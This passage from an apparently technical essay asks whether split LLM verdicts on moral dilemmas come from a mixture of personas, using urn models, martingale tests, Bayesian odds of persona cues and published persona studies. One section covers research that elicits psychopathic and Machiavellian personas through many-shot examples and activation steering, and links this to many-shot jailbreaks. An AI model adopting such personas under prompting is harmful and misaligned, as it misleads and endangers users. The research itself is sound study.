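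This makes the main confound hard to avoid. If a model's approval of the nurse is still in its context, it may approve of the driver only for consistency with that answer. The two answers would then be correlated even if the model were not simulating a character.

An urn shows how closely such copying can imitate a mixture. The urn starts with 59 white balls for approval and 41 black ones for disapproval. Each verdict is decided by drawing a ball at random, which is then put back with 409 more of the same colour. The first verdict is approval 59% of the time. After one approval, the chance of another is (59 + 409) / 509, or 92%, the same as with the two personas. The urn produces the same table for two questions, although it contains no characters and only copies earlier verdicts. On a third question, the chance of approval after two approvals is 95.5% for the urn and 94.8% for the personas.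 Telling them apart by this difference would take many thousands of runs, so the researcher has to vary the content of the questions instead.

### Questions linked by character but not by logic

The questions should have no logical connection. "Is it ever right to lie to a dying patient?" would pair poorly with the nurse dilemma, because anyone who approved of her lie has already answered it. The bus driver dilemma is a better choice because no principle about honesty decides whether he should waive the fare, but someone who puts kindness above rules is likely to approve of both acts.

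At least one question should also reverse the expected verdicts. Suppose a judge gives the full recommended sentence to a mother who stole baby formula. The gentle persona would probably disapprove and the strict one approve. If their approval probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, the mixture predicts a correlation of −0.80 with the verdict on the nurse. A model that repeats its last verdict would produce a positive correlation.

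Reversed questions also help control for broader answering habits. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models, one item per request. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models' scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have inner experiences, and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers. The study compares models, so it doesn't show that runs of one model vary in the same way. But if some runs favoured agreeable answers more than others, approval of different kind acts could be correlated across runs for that reason alone. To guard against this, the researcher can include some dilemmas in which the gentle persona's verdict is the less socially acceptable one.

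### Inserting the first answer

In a more direct control, the researcher writes the first verdict into the model's turn and then asks the second question. Because the researcher chose the verdict, no character in the run can have caused it, so any effect on the second answer comes from the inserted text.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a "Yes" or "No" answer to one question into a model's conversation, then asked a second question. The study used 22 open models and questions about 120 foods, animals, activities and social groups. For example, a conversation might include "Yes" as the model's answer to "Is chess a sport?", followed by a question about whether chess is physically demanding. A matching conversation differed in exactly one token, with "No" as the first answer. Over 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, Armstrong measured how much the inserted word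 changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question.

In 21 of the 22 models, the average change was between 6 and 22 percentage points. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it was 71 points. The inserted answer pulled the second answer in the same direction in 12% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. Some opposite effects make sense, since calling chess a sport may count against calling it mainly a hobby. Others depended on the prompt. In a later version of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs that moved in the same direction rose from 12% when the prompt described a survey respondent to 81% when it described a helpful assistant. A researcher therefore can't correct for the effect with a figure from another model, or even from another prompt.

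Earlier turns in a conversation can influence an answer, as a single inserted word can. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examines questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations and finds that some got different kinds of answers from a Llama 3.1 model depending on what had come before. This happened more often in conversations that kept to one topic, so a series of moral dilemmas may be especially prone to it. A simple precaution is to ask the nurse and driver questions in both orders. If a stable character explains the correlation, the table of combined verdicts should stay the same. Kang's *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) audits such effects.

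The inserted verdict on the nurse has to be compared with verdicts that the model produced itself. This comparison is useless if the model answers with a single word and has no hidden reasoning. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far, so an inserted "right" has exactly the same effect as a sampled one. The comparison becomes informative when the model explains its thinking before the verdict. Suppose that, in ordinary runs, the model approves of the driver 92% of the time after approving of the nurse and 12% of the time after disapproving, a gap of 80 points. If bare inserted verdicts produce a gap of only 25 points, the reasoning before the verdict must also contribute to the effect, as one would expect if the opening of the answer had selected a character.

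Even the 25 points are compatible with both explanations, because a model that infers a speaker from the text could also show a large effect from an inserted answer. It would treat an inserted approval as evidence of a gentle speaker. By Bayes' rule, one approval raises the probability of the gentle persona in the example from 60% to 97%. The judge question also helps distinguish the explanations here. If an inserted approval of the nurse makes the model more critical of the judge, the approval has conveyed something about the speaker's outlook. If it makes the model more likely to approve of anything, the model is probably repeating a verdict.

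Another option is to ask the second question before the model gives its first verdict. The researcher stops a run after its opening sentences about the nurse and makes two copies. One copy continues to a verdict on the nurse. The researcher asks the other about the bus driver instead, so it has no earlier verdict to be consistent with. If approval of the nurse in one copy tends to go with approval of the driver in the other, the opening sentences already carried information about both answers. Those sentences might still contain an argument that applies to both cases, so this control works best with questions that share no obvious argument.

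For open models, a researcher can also intervene in the network. Armstrong found a single direction in each model's internal activity that carried most of the effect. Removing it across a range of layers left at most 17% of the first answer's influence. If a correlation between moral verdicts survived this removal, it would be harder to attribute to consistency alone. But the removal also changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Even with a refined version that reduced other side effects, Qwen3-4B kept its answer to only 66% of these questions. Armstrong also used short factual and evaluative questions, not moral dilemmas, and inserted every first answer, so the results may not carry over to verdicts reached by reasoning.

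### Exchangeability

A series of answers behaves as if a hidden respondent had produced them all exactly when it is what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that its probability doesn't depend on the order of the answers. For three comparable dilemmas, "approve, approve, disapprove" must be as likely as "disapprove, approve, approve" or any other rearrangement.

Bruno de Finetti proved in the early twentieth century that if a series of answers could continue forever and remain exchangeable, the answers are independent once some hidden quantity θ is known (Ye and Namkoong, 2024, *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*). For yes/no answers, θ is a run's long-term approval rate, and the theorem yields the mixture equation, except that a possibly continuous range of respondents replaces the list of personas.

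The theorem does not specify how θ varies between runs. If θ is always 0.59, there is one undecided respondent. If it is 0.95 in 60% of runs and 0.05 in the rest, there are two characters. To estimate the distribution of θ, a researcher can generate many long runs and plot the approval rate of each. Two separate peaks would support two characters, while a single narrow peak would support one respondent.

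De Finetti's theorem also doesn't imply that anything inside the model corresponds to θ. The urn is exchangeable too, so by the theorem it behaves exactly like a mixture of respondents, even though it contains none. If the runs pass a test of exchangeability, the researcher can describe them as a mixture, but the test doesn't explain how the model produces them.

### The martingale test

Exchangeability is difficult to check in full, since the number of possible orders grows quickly. Falck and colleagues test a weaker requirement, the martingale property. The model's prediction for the next answer must equal its prediction for any later answer, averaged over everything it might generate in between:

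P(answer n+1 | first n answers) = P(answer n+k | first n answers)

The two personas satisfy this condition. The probability of approval is 59% before any answer, 92% after one approval, and 12% after one disapproval. Weighted by how often each first answer occurs, the average after one answer is 0.59 × 0.92 + 0.41 × 0.12 ≈ 0.59, the same as before. If the figures were 95% and 20% instead, average approval would rise to 64% on the second question. Having its own first answer in the context would have made the model more approving on average, which no fixed set of respondents with fixed weights can explain.

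An undecided respondent also passes this test, because its probability is always 59%. The test therefore can't distinguish one respondent from several, though it can show that neither description fits.

Falck and colleagues applied it to six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 randomly generated zeros and ones, let it continue the series, and compared the continuations with those of a standard statistical model that updates by Bayes' rule. Most models usually passed when the continuations were 25 values long, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common at 100 values. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. In an experiment that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

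They concluded that these models don't learn from examples in a prompt in a truly Bayesian way. The length of the series probably explains part of the result. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the pattern at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of series with 25 steps and in 63% of series with 100. This is a reason to ask a handful of moral dilemmas per run rather than dozens.

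Later work disagrees about how much these failures matter. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that there is still no consistent evidence of coherent predictions in practice, which is a problem for anyone who uses one conversation to simulate a whole population. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that the failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model can still come close and that researchers should measure how close. The second approach suits the nurse study better, because a mixture of two characters could usefully describe 200 runs even if average approval drifts by a point or two, but not if it drifts by as much as the supposed characters differ.

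In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each many times in one context. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Adding five answers from separate runs to the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

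Repeating one question in this way can change the answers. On a test of common-sense knowledge, Llama's accuracy was 78% when answering directly but 50% when answering repeatedly without the added answers. The instructions also included a sample output with a mixture of letters. Kim and colleagues report that the models used it only as a guide to the format, but a similar example in the nurse study could suggest that the researcher wants varied verdicts. Asking several different dilemmas once each avoids this problem.

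The same idea can help with the third rival explanation, the early chance word. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief changes during reasoning, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian reasoner. Suppose the model would approve of the nurse 60% of the time if it had to decide right after a particular opening sentence. If it still approves in 60% of runs after reasoning further from that opening, the reasoning has no systematic bias towards the initial view, even if every verdict is firm. If it approves in 80%, and other openings show the same tendency, the reasoning amplifies small initial leanings, which could turn slight differences in wording into two opposed groups of answers without any difference in character.

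### Studies of consistency within a run

No published study appears to test whether runs that divide on one moral question divide the same way on others. Many experiments on personas and morality can't show this because they ask one question at a time. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses prompts that each contain a persona description and a single item from a moral questionnaire.

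Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. One description, for example, is of someone who thinks it important to care for those close to them. In a single run, the model rated how similar each of the 57 people was to itself. Among humans, the ratings follow a regular pattern. People who value obedience to rules, for example, tend to value tradition too and to care less about excitement.

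Given only the questionnaire, the models either hardly varied between runs or rated items about the same value inconsistently within a run, so they did not behave like a population of distinct people. Telling the model to answer as a person with a particular value brought its answers much closer to the human pattern. On a measure of distance from human data, where zero is a perfect match, GPT-4 scored about 0.9 with the plain questionnaire and 0.2 with the added instruction. The models could therefore maintain a coherent set of values across many questions, but sampling them without that instruction did not produce one.

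This counts against assuming that a split in answers to a plain prompt comes from coherent characters, but it doesn't settle the case of the nurse. Rozen and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, and asked for numbers without reasoning, which left little text that could have selected a speaker. They also didn't choose items on which the models were already split.

More recent models can hold a persona for longer, at least when the prompt supplies it. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Over 18 turns of conversation, the characters' ratings of their own symptoms changed by an average of 0.2 points or less on a scale from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models also rated how strongly the symptoms showed in the conversation, and those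 ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom characters and 2.4 for the moderate ones. A character's traits can therefore become less visible in conversation while its questionnaire answers barely change. In the nurse study, ratings and free-text verdicts might likewise give different correlations, especially if many turns separate the questions.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran the models without a persona. Across separate runs, the standard deviation of the models' self-ratings was 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.3 points for DeepSeek V3.2. Some models evidently vary much more than others under a plain prompt, so a finding about one model's runs may not apply to another's.

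Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, compared what prompted personas said about themselves with what they chose in invented situations. The two agreed closely, but this could reflect a general style of answering, since both came from the same model. So they checked whether the two methods' scores for the same trait, such as assertiveness, agreed more with each other than with scores for other traits. This held in 63% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. They also found that a persona's choices matched its own self-description better than other personas' self-descriptions. They say these checks still can't rule out a bias shared by all the answers.

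## How a persona cue changes the proportions of the answers

A researcher can test for a mixture by asking several questions in one run, which leaves the mixture unchanged, or by trying to change it with a persona cue, which is text that makes one character more probable. The cue could be a full description of a character or a single remark before the dilemma, such as "I have kept every promise I ever made." If the 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals come from a gentle character and a strict one, a cue that makes the strict character more probable should produce more disapprovals, while each character's ratings of the nurse stay the same.

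### The odds formula

A cue is evidence about the speaker, so Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to a training episode. Dividing the rule's result for the strict persona by its result for the gentle one gives the new odds:

P(strict | cue) / P(gentle | cue) = [P(strict) / P(gentle)] × [P(cue | strict) / P(cue | gentle)]

The new odds of the strict persona are the old odds multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is how much more common the cue is in texts where the strict persona speaks than in texts where the other persona does. Even a vivid cue can leave the odds unchanged. If both personas are equally likely to mention a love of gardening, for example, the ratio is 1. When cues are independent within each persona, their ratios multiply, so two cues that each favour the strict persona by 3 to 1 together favour it by 9 to 1.

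In the nurse example, the gentle persona has a weight of 0.6 and ratings around 6, and the strict one has a weight of 0.4 and ratings around 2. The odds of strict against gentle are 2 to 3. A cue that favours the strict persona by 9 to 1 changes these odds to 6 to 1, which gives the strict persona a weight of 0.86. About 171 of 200 runs would produce disapproving ratings, and the average rating would fall from 4.4 to 2.6.

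The spread of the ratings follows a less obvious course. Part of their variance comes from differences within each group, and the rest from the distance between the peaks:

variance between peaks = w × (1 − w) × (6 − 2)²

Here w is the weight of either persona. The product w × (1 − w) is largest when the weights are equal, so a cue that strengthens the minority can widen a split before removing it:

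| Cue's preference for the strict persona | Weight of strict persona | Average rating | Variance between peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 4.4 | 3.84 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| 2.25 to 1 | 0.60 | 3.6 | 3.84 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.86 | 2.6 | 1.96 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 0.24 |

The cue of 2.25 to 1 reverses the majority but leaves the variance unchanged, so a researcher who measured only the variance would conclude that the cue had no effect. Even weak cues reduce the variance if they favour the gentle persona, which already has the majority.

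The same cue also has different effects on different models. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 adds ten percentage points to the strict persona's weight in this example, but it would raise a weight of 2% only to 3%. Researchers should therefore compare cues by the change in odds rather than in percentages.

### Four possible outcomes

When a researcher adds a cue and collects another 200 ratings, the peaks at 2 and 6 can change in four ways:

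1. **One peak vanishes.** Nearly every run now gives a 2. A mixture predicts this for a strong cue, but so does a single obedient respondent who has understood that the researcher wants strictness.
2. **The peaks stay in place and change in size.** There are more 2s and fewer 6s, with still hardly anything between them. This is what reweighting two fixed characters would produce.
3. **The peaks move.** The 6s become 5s and the 2s become 1s. This suggests a trait, such as leniency, that varies by degree and that the cue has turned down a little.
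4. **Nothing changes.** Both personas may explain the cue equally well, or the model may ignore cues of this kind.

Weak cues are more informative than strong ones, because a strong cue can remove a peak before the researcher sees whether it would have shrunk or moved. If a cue doesn't change the answers to one question, the researcher should check whether it changes the answers to others. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes some models whose answers no persona prompt could change. But if a cue makes the model stricter about the bus driver without changing its ratings of the nurse, that is evidence against the same two personas having answered both questions.

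In some published studies, answers changed by degree. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), personas differed more in how much they blamed someone than in whom they blamed. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented each dilemma again with a reminder of the model's earlier rating and an argument for a different one. When the argument was for a rating two points away, 70% of the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from its original rating went to the new one. When the argument was for a rating four or more points away, the models gave that rating almost no probability, though their average ratings still moved towards it.

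If the answers came from two fixed characters, one giving a rating of 2 and the other a 6, probability would move directly between those ratings, skipping the ones in between. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and Koch used arguments rather than persona cues. Most of the models also started with nearly all their probability on one rating, so there was seldom a second peak for probability to move to.

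### Testing whether only the weights changed

Psychologists have a formal test for whether peaks have changed in size or moved. *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks* (van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn, 2014) applies it to people who may use either of two strategies on a task. Where the curves of the two components have the same height, any mixture of them also has that height, whatever the weights. So if an experiment changes only the weights, the curves from all its conditions must cross at that point. For example, the paper mixes two bell curves centred on 1 and 3 in three proportions, and all three mixtures cross at 2. Three single bell curves with the same averages as the mixtures cross in pairs at 1.4, 2.0 and 2.2. The test needs at least three conditions because two curves provide only one crossing.

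The nurse study could use no cue, a weak cue and a strong cue. On a whole-number scale, the two personas may not give any rating equally often, but a related check works at every rating. If the cues change only the personas' weights, the weak-cue histogram must be a weighted average of the other two. With cues of 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, each rating's share of the answers under the weak cue should equal 78% of its share without a cue plus 22% of its share under the strong cue.

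The crossing test can detect mixtures that the dip test misses. In simulations by van Maanen and colleagues, it began to distinguish mixtures from shifted curves when the components were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, while the dip test found two peaks only when they were 2.4 apart. The simulations used 50 participants with 200 observations in each of three conditions, far more data than 200 runs. Still, if cues change the personas' weights, the crossing test might detect a gentle persona around 5 and a strict one around 3, even though their ratings merge into a single hump.

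In *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023) stress that the manipulation must change only the proportions. They also recommend first checking that the conditions differ, because three identical curves can't reveal a common crossing point.

Even if the peaks stay in place and change in size exactly as predicted, the answers could still come from a single undecided respondent. A respondent that gives firm ratings of 2 or 6 would produce the same pattern if the cue lowered its chance of approving from 60% to 14%. To exclude this explanation, the researcher has to combine the cue with the two-question test. If the gentle persona approves of the nurse and the driver with probability 0.95 each, and the strict persona with probability 0.05 each, then 9.5% of runs approve of one and disapprove of the other. The 9-to-1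 cue doesn't change this figure, because both personas give mixed pairs equally often, whatever their weights. For an undecided respondent with the same overall approval rates, the cue reduces mixed pairs from 48% of runs to 29%.

### Evidence that accumulates in the prompt

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured how the odds of a persona change as evidence for it builds up. Three of its five main personas represented psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two believed that there is no right or wrong and that life has no meaning. Post-trained models give such personas a low probability but can imitate them well after enough examples.

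Each persona came with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona would answer yes to half and no to the other half, so a model could not match it just by favoring "yes". Bigelow and colleagues began the prompt with up to 128 questions answered in character, then asked a new one and recorded the probability the model gave to the persona's answer. They tested 25 prompt lengths, with 100 random sets of examples for each. Most of the analysis used Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model from Meta.

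Their theory treats the persona and everything else as two competing hypotheses and works with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in the odds formula into addition. If every example were equally strong, independent evidence, the log odds would rise in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier research had found that each additional example helps less than the one before, with the benefit of the nth example shrinking as n^(−α). Adding up these benefits gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and therefore

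log odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly new examples lose value. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

This formula explains why behaviour can change abruptly. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the persona is 0.2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36, 88% with 64 and 98% with 100. The log odds rise steadily, but most of the change in probability happens around the point where the persona becomes more likely than its rival. Many-shot jailbreaks follow the same kind of curve.

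### Steering as a change in the prior odds

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the odds without changing the prompt, using a method called activation steering. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers averaged the activations separately for answers that matched the persona and answers that did not, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activations. They added a multiple m of this direction to the activations at one layer of the network while the model answered a new question.

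If the model represents the persona along a straight line in this space, each unit of m should add the same amount to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. Steering then acts like a change in the odds that the persona had before any evidence arrived. The full model has one extra term:

log odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

The number a measures how sensitive the model is to steering. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more probable than not:

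N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the invented example, steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers N* from 36 to 16. The same steering would raise the persona's probability from 0.2% to only 1.8% with no examples in the prompt, but from 50% to 88% with 36 examples. A small intervention can therefore seem ineffective in a short conversation but have a large effect in a longer one.

For each persona and model, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They tested the fit by leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting the probabilities at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was also 0.98 for the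 much larger Llama 3.1 70B, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

Many S-shaped curves would fit probabilities that rise from near 0 to near 1, so correlations this high are weaker evidence than they look. Predicting N*, the point where the transition happens, is harder, and the correlations for it were 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. For traits that the model already found probable, such as an interest in science, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was lower, at 0.87. Gentleness or strictness in an Assistant is probably more like these traits than like psychopathy.

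Steering worked as predicted only for values of m between about −3 and 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the probability of the matching answer moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. A researcher who steered too hard in the nurse study could therefore disrupt the model, get evenly split verdicts, and mistake them for evidence of two equally weighted personas. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, another small open model.

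The study supports the odds formula as a description of how cues add up, but it doesn't show that each run has a single speaker. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 sets of examples, and an average of 50% could mean that half the sets made the persona almost certain or that every set left the two answers about equally likely. They also assumed that the persona always gives the matching answer, so their model attributes every change in the answers to a change in the persona's weight and can't represent a change in the persona's own views.

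In a follow-up, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) estimated the weights from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's answers. When they mixed 32 statements from a psychopathic persona and a persona interested in science, the estimated weight of the psychopath rose almost in proportion to its share of the statements. This could reflect uncertainty between two characters, or a single character that blends them.

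### How closely models follow the formula

Predicting a cue's effect in advance provides stronger evidence than fitting it afterwards, but it requires measuring how much better one persona explains the cue than another. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this for base models by comparing short first-person statements. In one example, they measured the probability a model gave the statement "I prefer reading social observers" after a speaker had named either Jane Austen or Shakespeare as a favourite author. The ratio of the two probabilities predicts how much the same statement, when it comes first, should raise the odds of the speaker naming Austen rather than Shakespeare.

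In the ten models with detailed results, the odds moved in the predicted direction in 64% to 76% of 6,460 comparisons, but the changes were smaller than Bayes' rule predicts. If a model followed the rule exactly, plotting its actual changes in log odds against the predicted changes would give a slope of 1. The measured slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48. Larger models generally had slopes closer to 1, though the largest had only about 15 billion parameters and none of the models had gone through post-training.

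A slope of 0.4 would reduce the 9-to-1 cue in the nurse example to about 2.4 to 1. The strict persona's weight would rise to 0.62 instead of 0.86, and the variance between the peaks would hardly change, falling from 3.84 to 3.78. A weaker effect than predicted is therefore not good evidence against a mixture. It is stronger evidence if the cue changes the odds between the two personas by different amounts on different dilemmas, because a mixture assumes that the same two personas answer all of them.

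In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that newer models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated probabilities without reasoning, but came close to the correct results when they could reason and use code, even on problems with no exact solution. The tasks asked for explicit probabilities, such as the probability that a fictional protein belongs to a given class. Skill at such calculations doesn't show that a model weighs possible speakers in the same way when nobody has asked it to.

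### Cues that do more than change the weights

Most persona prompts are also instructions. The prompts in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* begin with a statement that the model is role-playing the persona that follows. Post-training rewards models for following instructions, so if a model told to play a strict moralist condemns the nurse in all 200 runs, the result shows that it can follow the instruction but is little evidence of which personas produced its answers without one.

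A researcher can reduce this problem with indirect cues, which are remarks that reveal a character without asking for any behaviour and are unrelated to honesty, hospitals or death. Steering avoids instructions, but it requires access to the model's activations, and the direction added to them may itself change what a character thinks.

A model may also take a cue as information about the user and adapt its answer to please them. Even cues meant to convey the same user can lead to different answers. Earlier research had indicated a user's social background in several ways, including names and explicit descriptions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common types of cue across seven models. Their effects were broadly similar, but varied enough to change conclusions about differences between groups. The nurse study should therefore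 use several cues for each character and make clear whose character they describe.

A harder problem is that a cue can change a persona's answers as well as its weight. The full equation allows for both:

P(approve | cue) = Σₖ wₖ(cue) × P(approve | persona k, cue)

The odds formula covers only the weights, so using it to predict the answers requires assuming that the cue has no other effect. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) divides a persona prompt's influence into selecting a persona and carrying it out. It explicitly makes the same assumption, that once the persona and the task are given, the prompt has no further direct effect on the output.

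The assumption can easily fail. If the cue adds that the speaker has worked in a hospital, a gentle persona might still sympathise with the nurse but worry more about patients' trust. Suppose approval falls from 59% to 50%. With answers to only one question, we can't tell whether the gentle persona's weight dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, or stayed at 0.6 while the persona's own probability of approving fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

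Asking several questions per run can help distinguish a change in which persona answers from a change in how each persona answers. The researcher asks at least four dilemmas per run, estimates each persona's approval probabilities from the runs without a cue, and holds those probabilities fixed while fitting the runs with a cue. If changing only the personas' weights fits the data about as well as changing both the weights and the probabilities, the cue has mainly changed which persona answers. The number of personas also has to stay fixed. With enough personas, a peak that moves from 6 to 5 could always count as a switch to a slightly less gentle character, and no result could count against the persona hypothesis.

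## What experiments with persona prompts have found

If the two groups of verdicts on the nurse came from a gentle character and a strict one, a researcher should be able to elicit each character alone. The obvious way is to describe one character in the prompt, ask about the nurse 200 times, and then do the same with the other. Researchers have run similar experiments with hundreds of personas and several kinds of moral question. Most of them wanted to know how well models play characters, not which character answers when the prompt describes none.

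### Variation within and between personas

As with the two peaks in the nurse ratings, the variance of ratings from any number of personas has one part from differences within each persona and another from differences between their averages:

total variance = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

Here wₖ is the weight of persona k, μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of its ratings, and μ is the overall average. The first sum is the within-persona variation and the second is the between-persona variation.

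For the gentle and strict personas, the between-persona variance is the 3.84 between the peaks. If each persona's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the within-persona variance is 0.25, so 94% of the total variance is between personas. If the unprompted split is a mixture of these two personas, a prompt that fixes the persona should remove the between-persona variance. Ratings should then cluster around 6 with the gentle prompt and around 2 with the strict prompt, each with a variance of 0.25. If the split instead occurs within each persona, both prompts will still produce 2s and 6s, the within-persona variance will stay near 4, and the personas' averages will hardly differ.

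The share of variance that comes from differences between personas depends heavily on which personas researchers choose and what they measure. In the study of simulated ADHD symptoms, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attributed 92.3% of the variance in self-ratings to the assigned persona and 6.8% to differences between identical runs, but they had designed the personas to differ in the trait they measured. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 varied personas. Differences between personas accounted for only 17% to 51% of the variation in the language, depending on the model.

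### Moral robustness and susceptibility

Costa, Alves and Vicente report the largest measurement of both parts on moral questions in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong in half of the items, and how much they agree with a statement in the other half, all on a scale from 0 to 5. Fifteen models answered every item ten times as each of 100 personas, at temperature 0.1, which took 30,000 requests per model. The personas were short descriptions of people, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which applies the same measures to models after harmful fine-tuning, gives the example of a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora.

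For persona p and question q, let σ_pq be the standard deviation of the repeated ratings and μ_pq their average. Costa and colleagues define two measures:

moral robustness: R = 1 / (average of σ_pq over all personas and questions)

moral susceptibility: S = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ_pq across personas

A robust model gives the same persona's answers consistently. A susceptible model changes its answers when the persona changes. The table gives both measures for eight of the models, along with the average within-persona standard deviation, which is 1/R:

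| Model | Robustness R | Within-persona deviation (points) | Susceptibility S (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.229 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.300 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

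Robustness differed by a factor of 33 between the highest and lowest models, while susceptibility differed by a factor of only 1.6. If nine ratings in a set of ten are identical and the other is one point away, the standard deviation is about 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average standard deviation of 0.009 is therefore equivalent to having one such stray rating in 3% of the sets and no variation in the rest, while DeepSeek V3's average is equivalent to having one in nearly every set.

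Persona prompts could also move a model's answers far in either direction. Answers without a persona scored an average of 2.55 on authority across the models. One persona raised this average to 4.58, and another lowered it to 1.64.

These results provide little evidence about splits, because the low temperature would hide most of them. In this study the model had to begin its response with the rating, so a single token decided it. If that token had a 60% chance of being one rating and a 40% chance of being another at temperature 1, the chances at 0.1 would be 98% and 2%, and ten repetitions would agree completely about 84% of the time. A persona that was evenly split at temperature 1 would still vary, but one that leaned moderately towards one rating would usually give it every time. The model also gave its reasoning after the rating, so no character could emerge from earlier sampled text.

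Costa and colleagues used token probabilities to calculate both measures at other temperatures for five GPT models. As the temperature rose, robustness fell rapidly and susceptibility changed more moderately, but the order of the models stayed the same. The researchers did not have token probabilities for Claude, so its exceptional robustness at temperature 0.1 doesn't show how much its answers would vary in a normal conversation.

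A model's family (Claude, GPT, Llama and so on) explained 96% of the differences in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale, while size had no systematic effect. Costa and colleagues conclude from this that post-training mainly determines robustness. They attribute susceptibility mainly to pre-training, which uses similar text across families, because susceptibility varied little and had no significant link to family.

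Both conclusions go beyond the data. Models from one company share pre-training data and architecture as well as post-training, so a difference between families could come from any of them. Family also explained 54% of the differences in susceptibility, but this result was not statistically significant, with only 15 models in six families.

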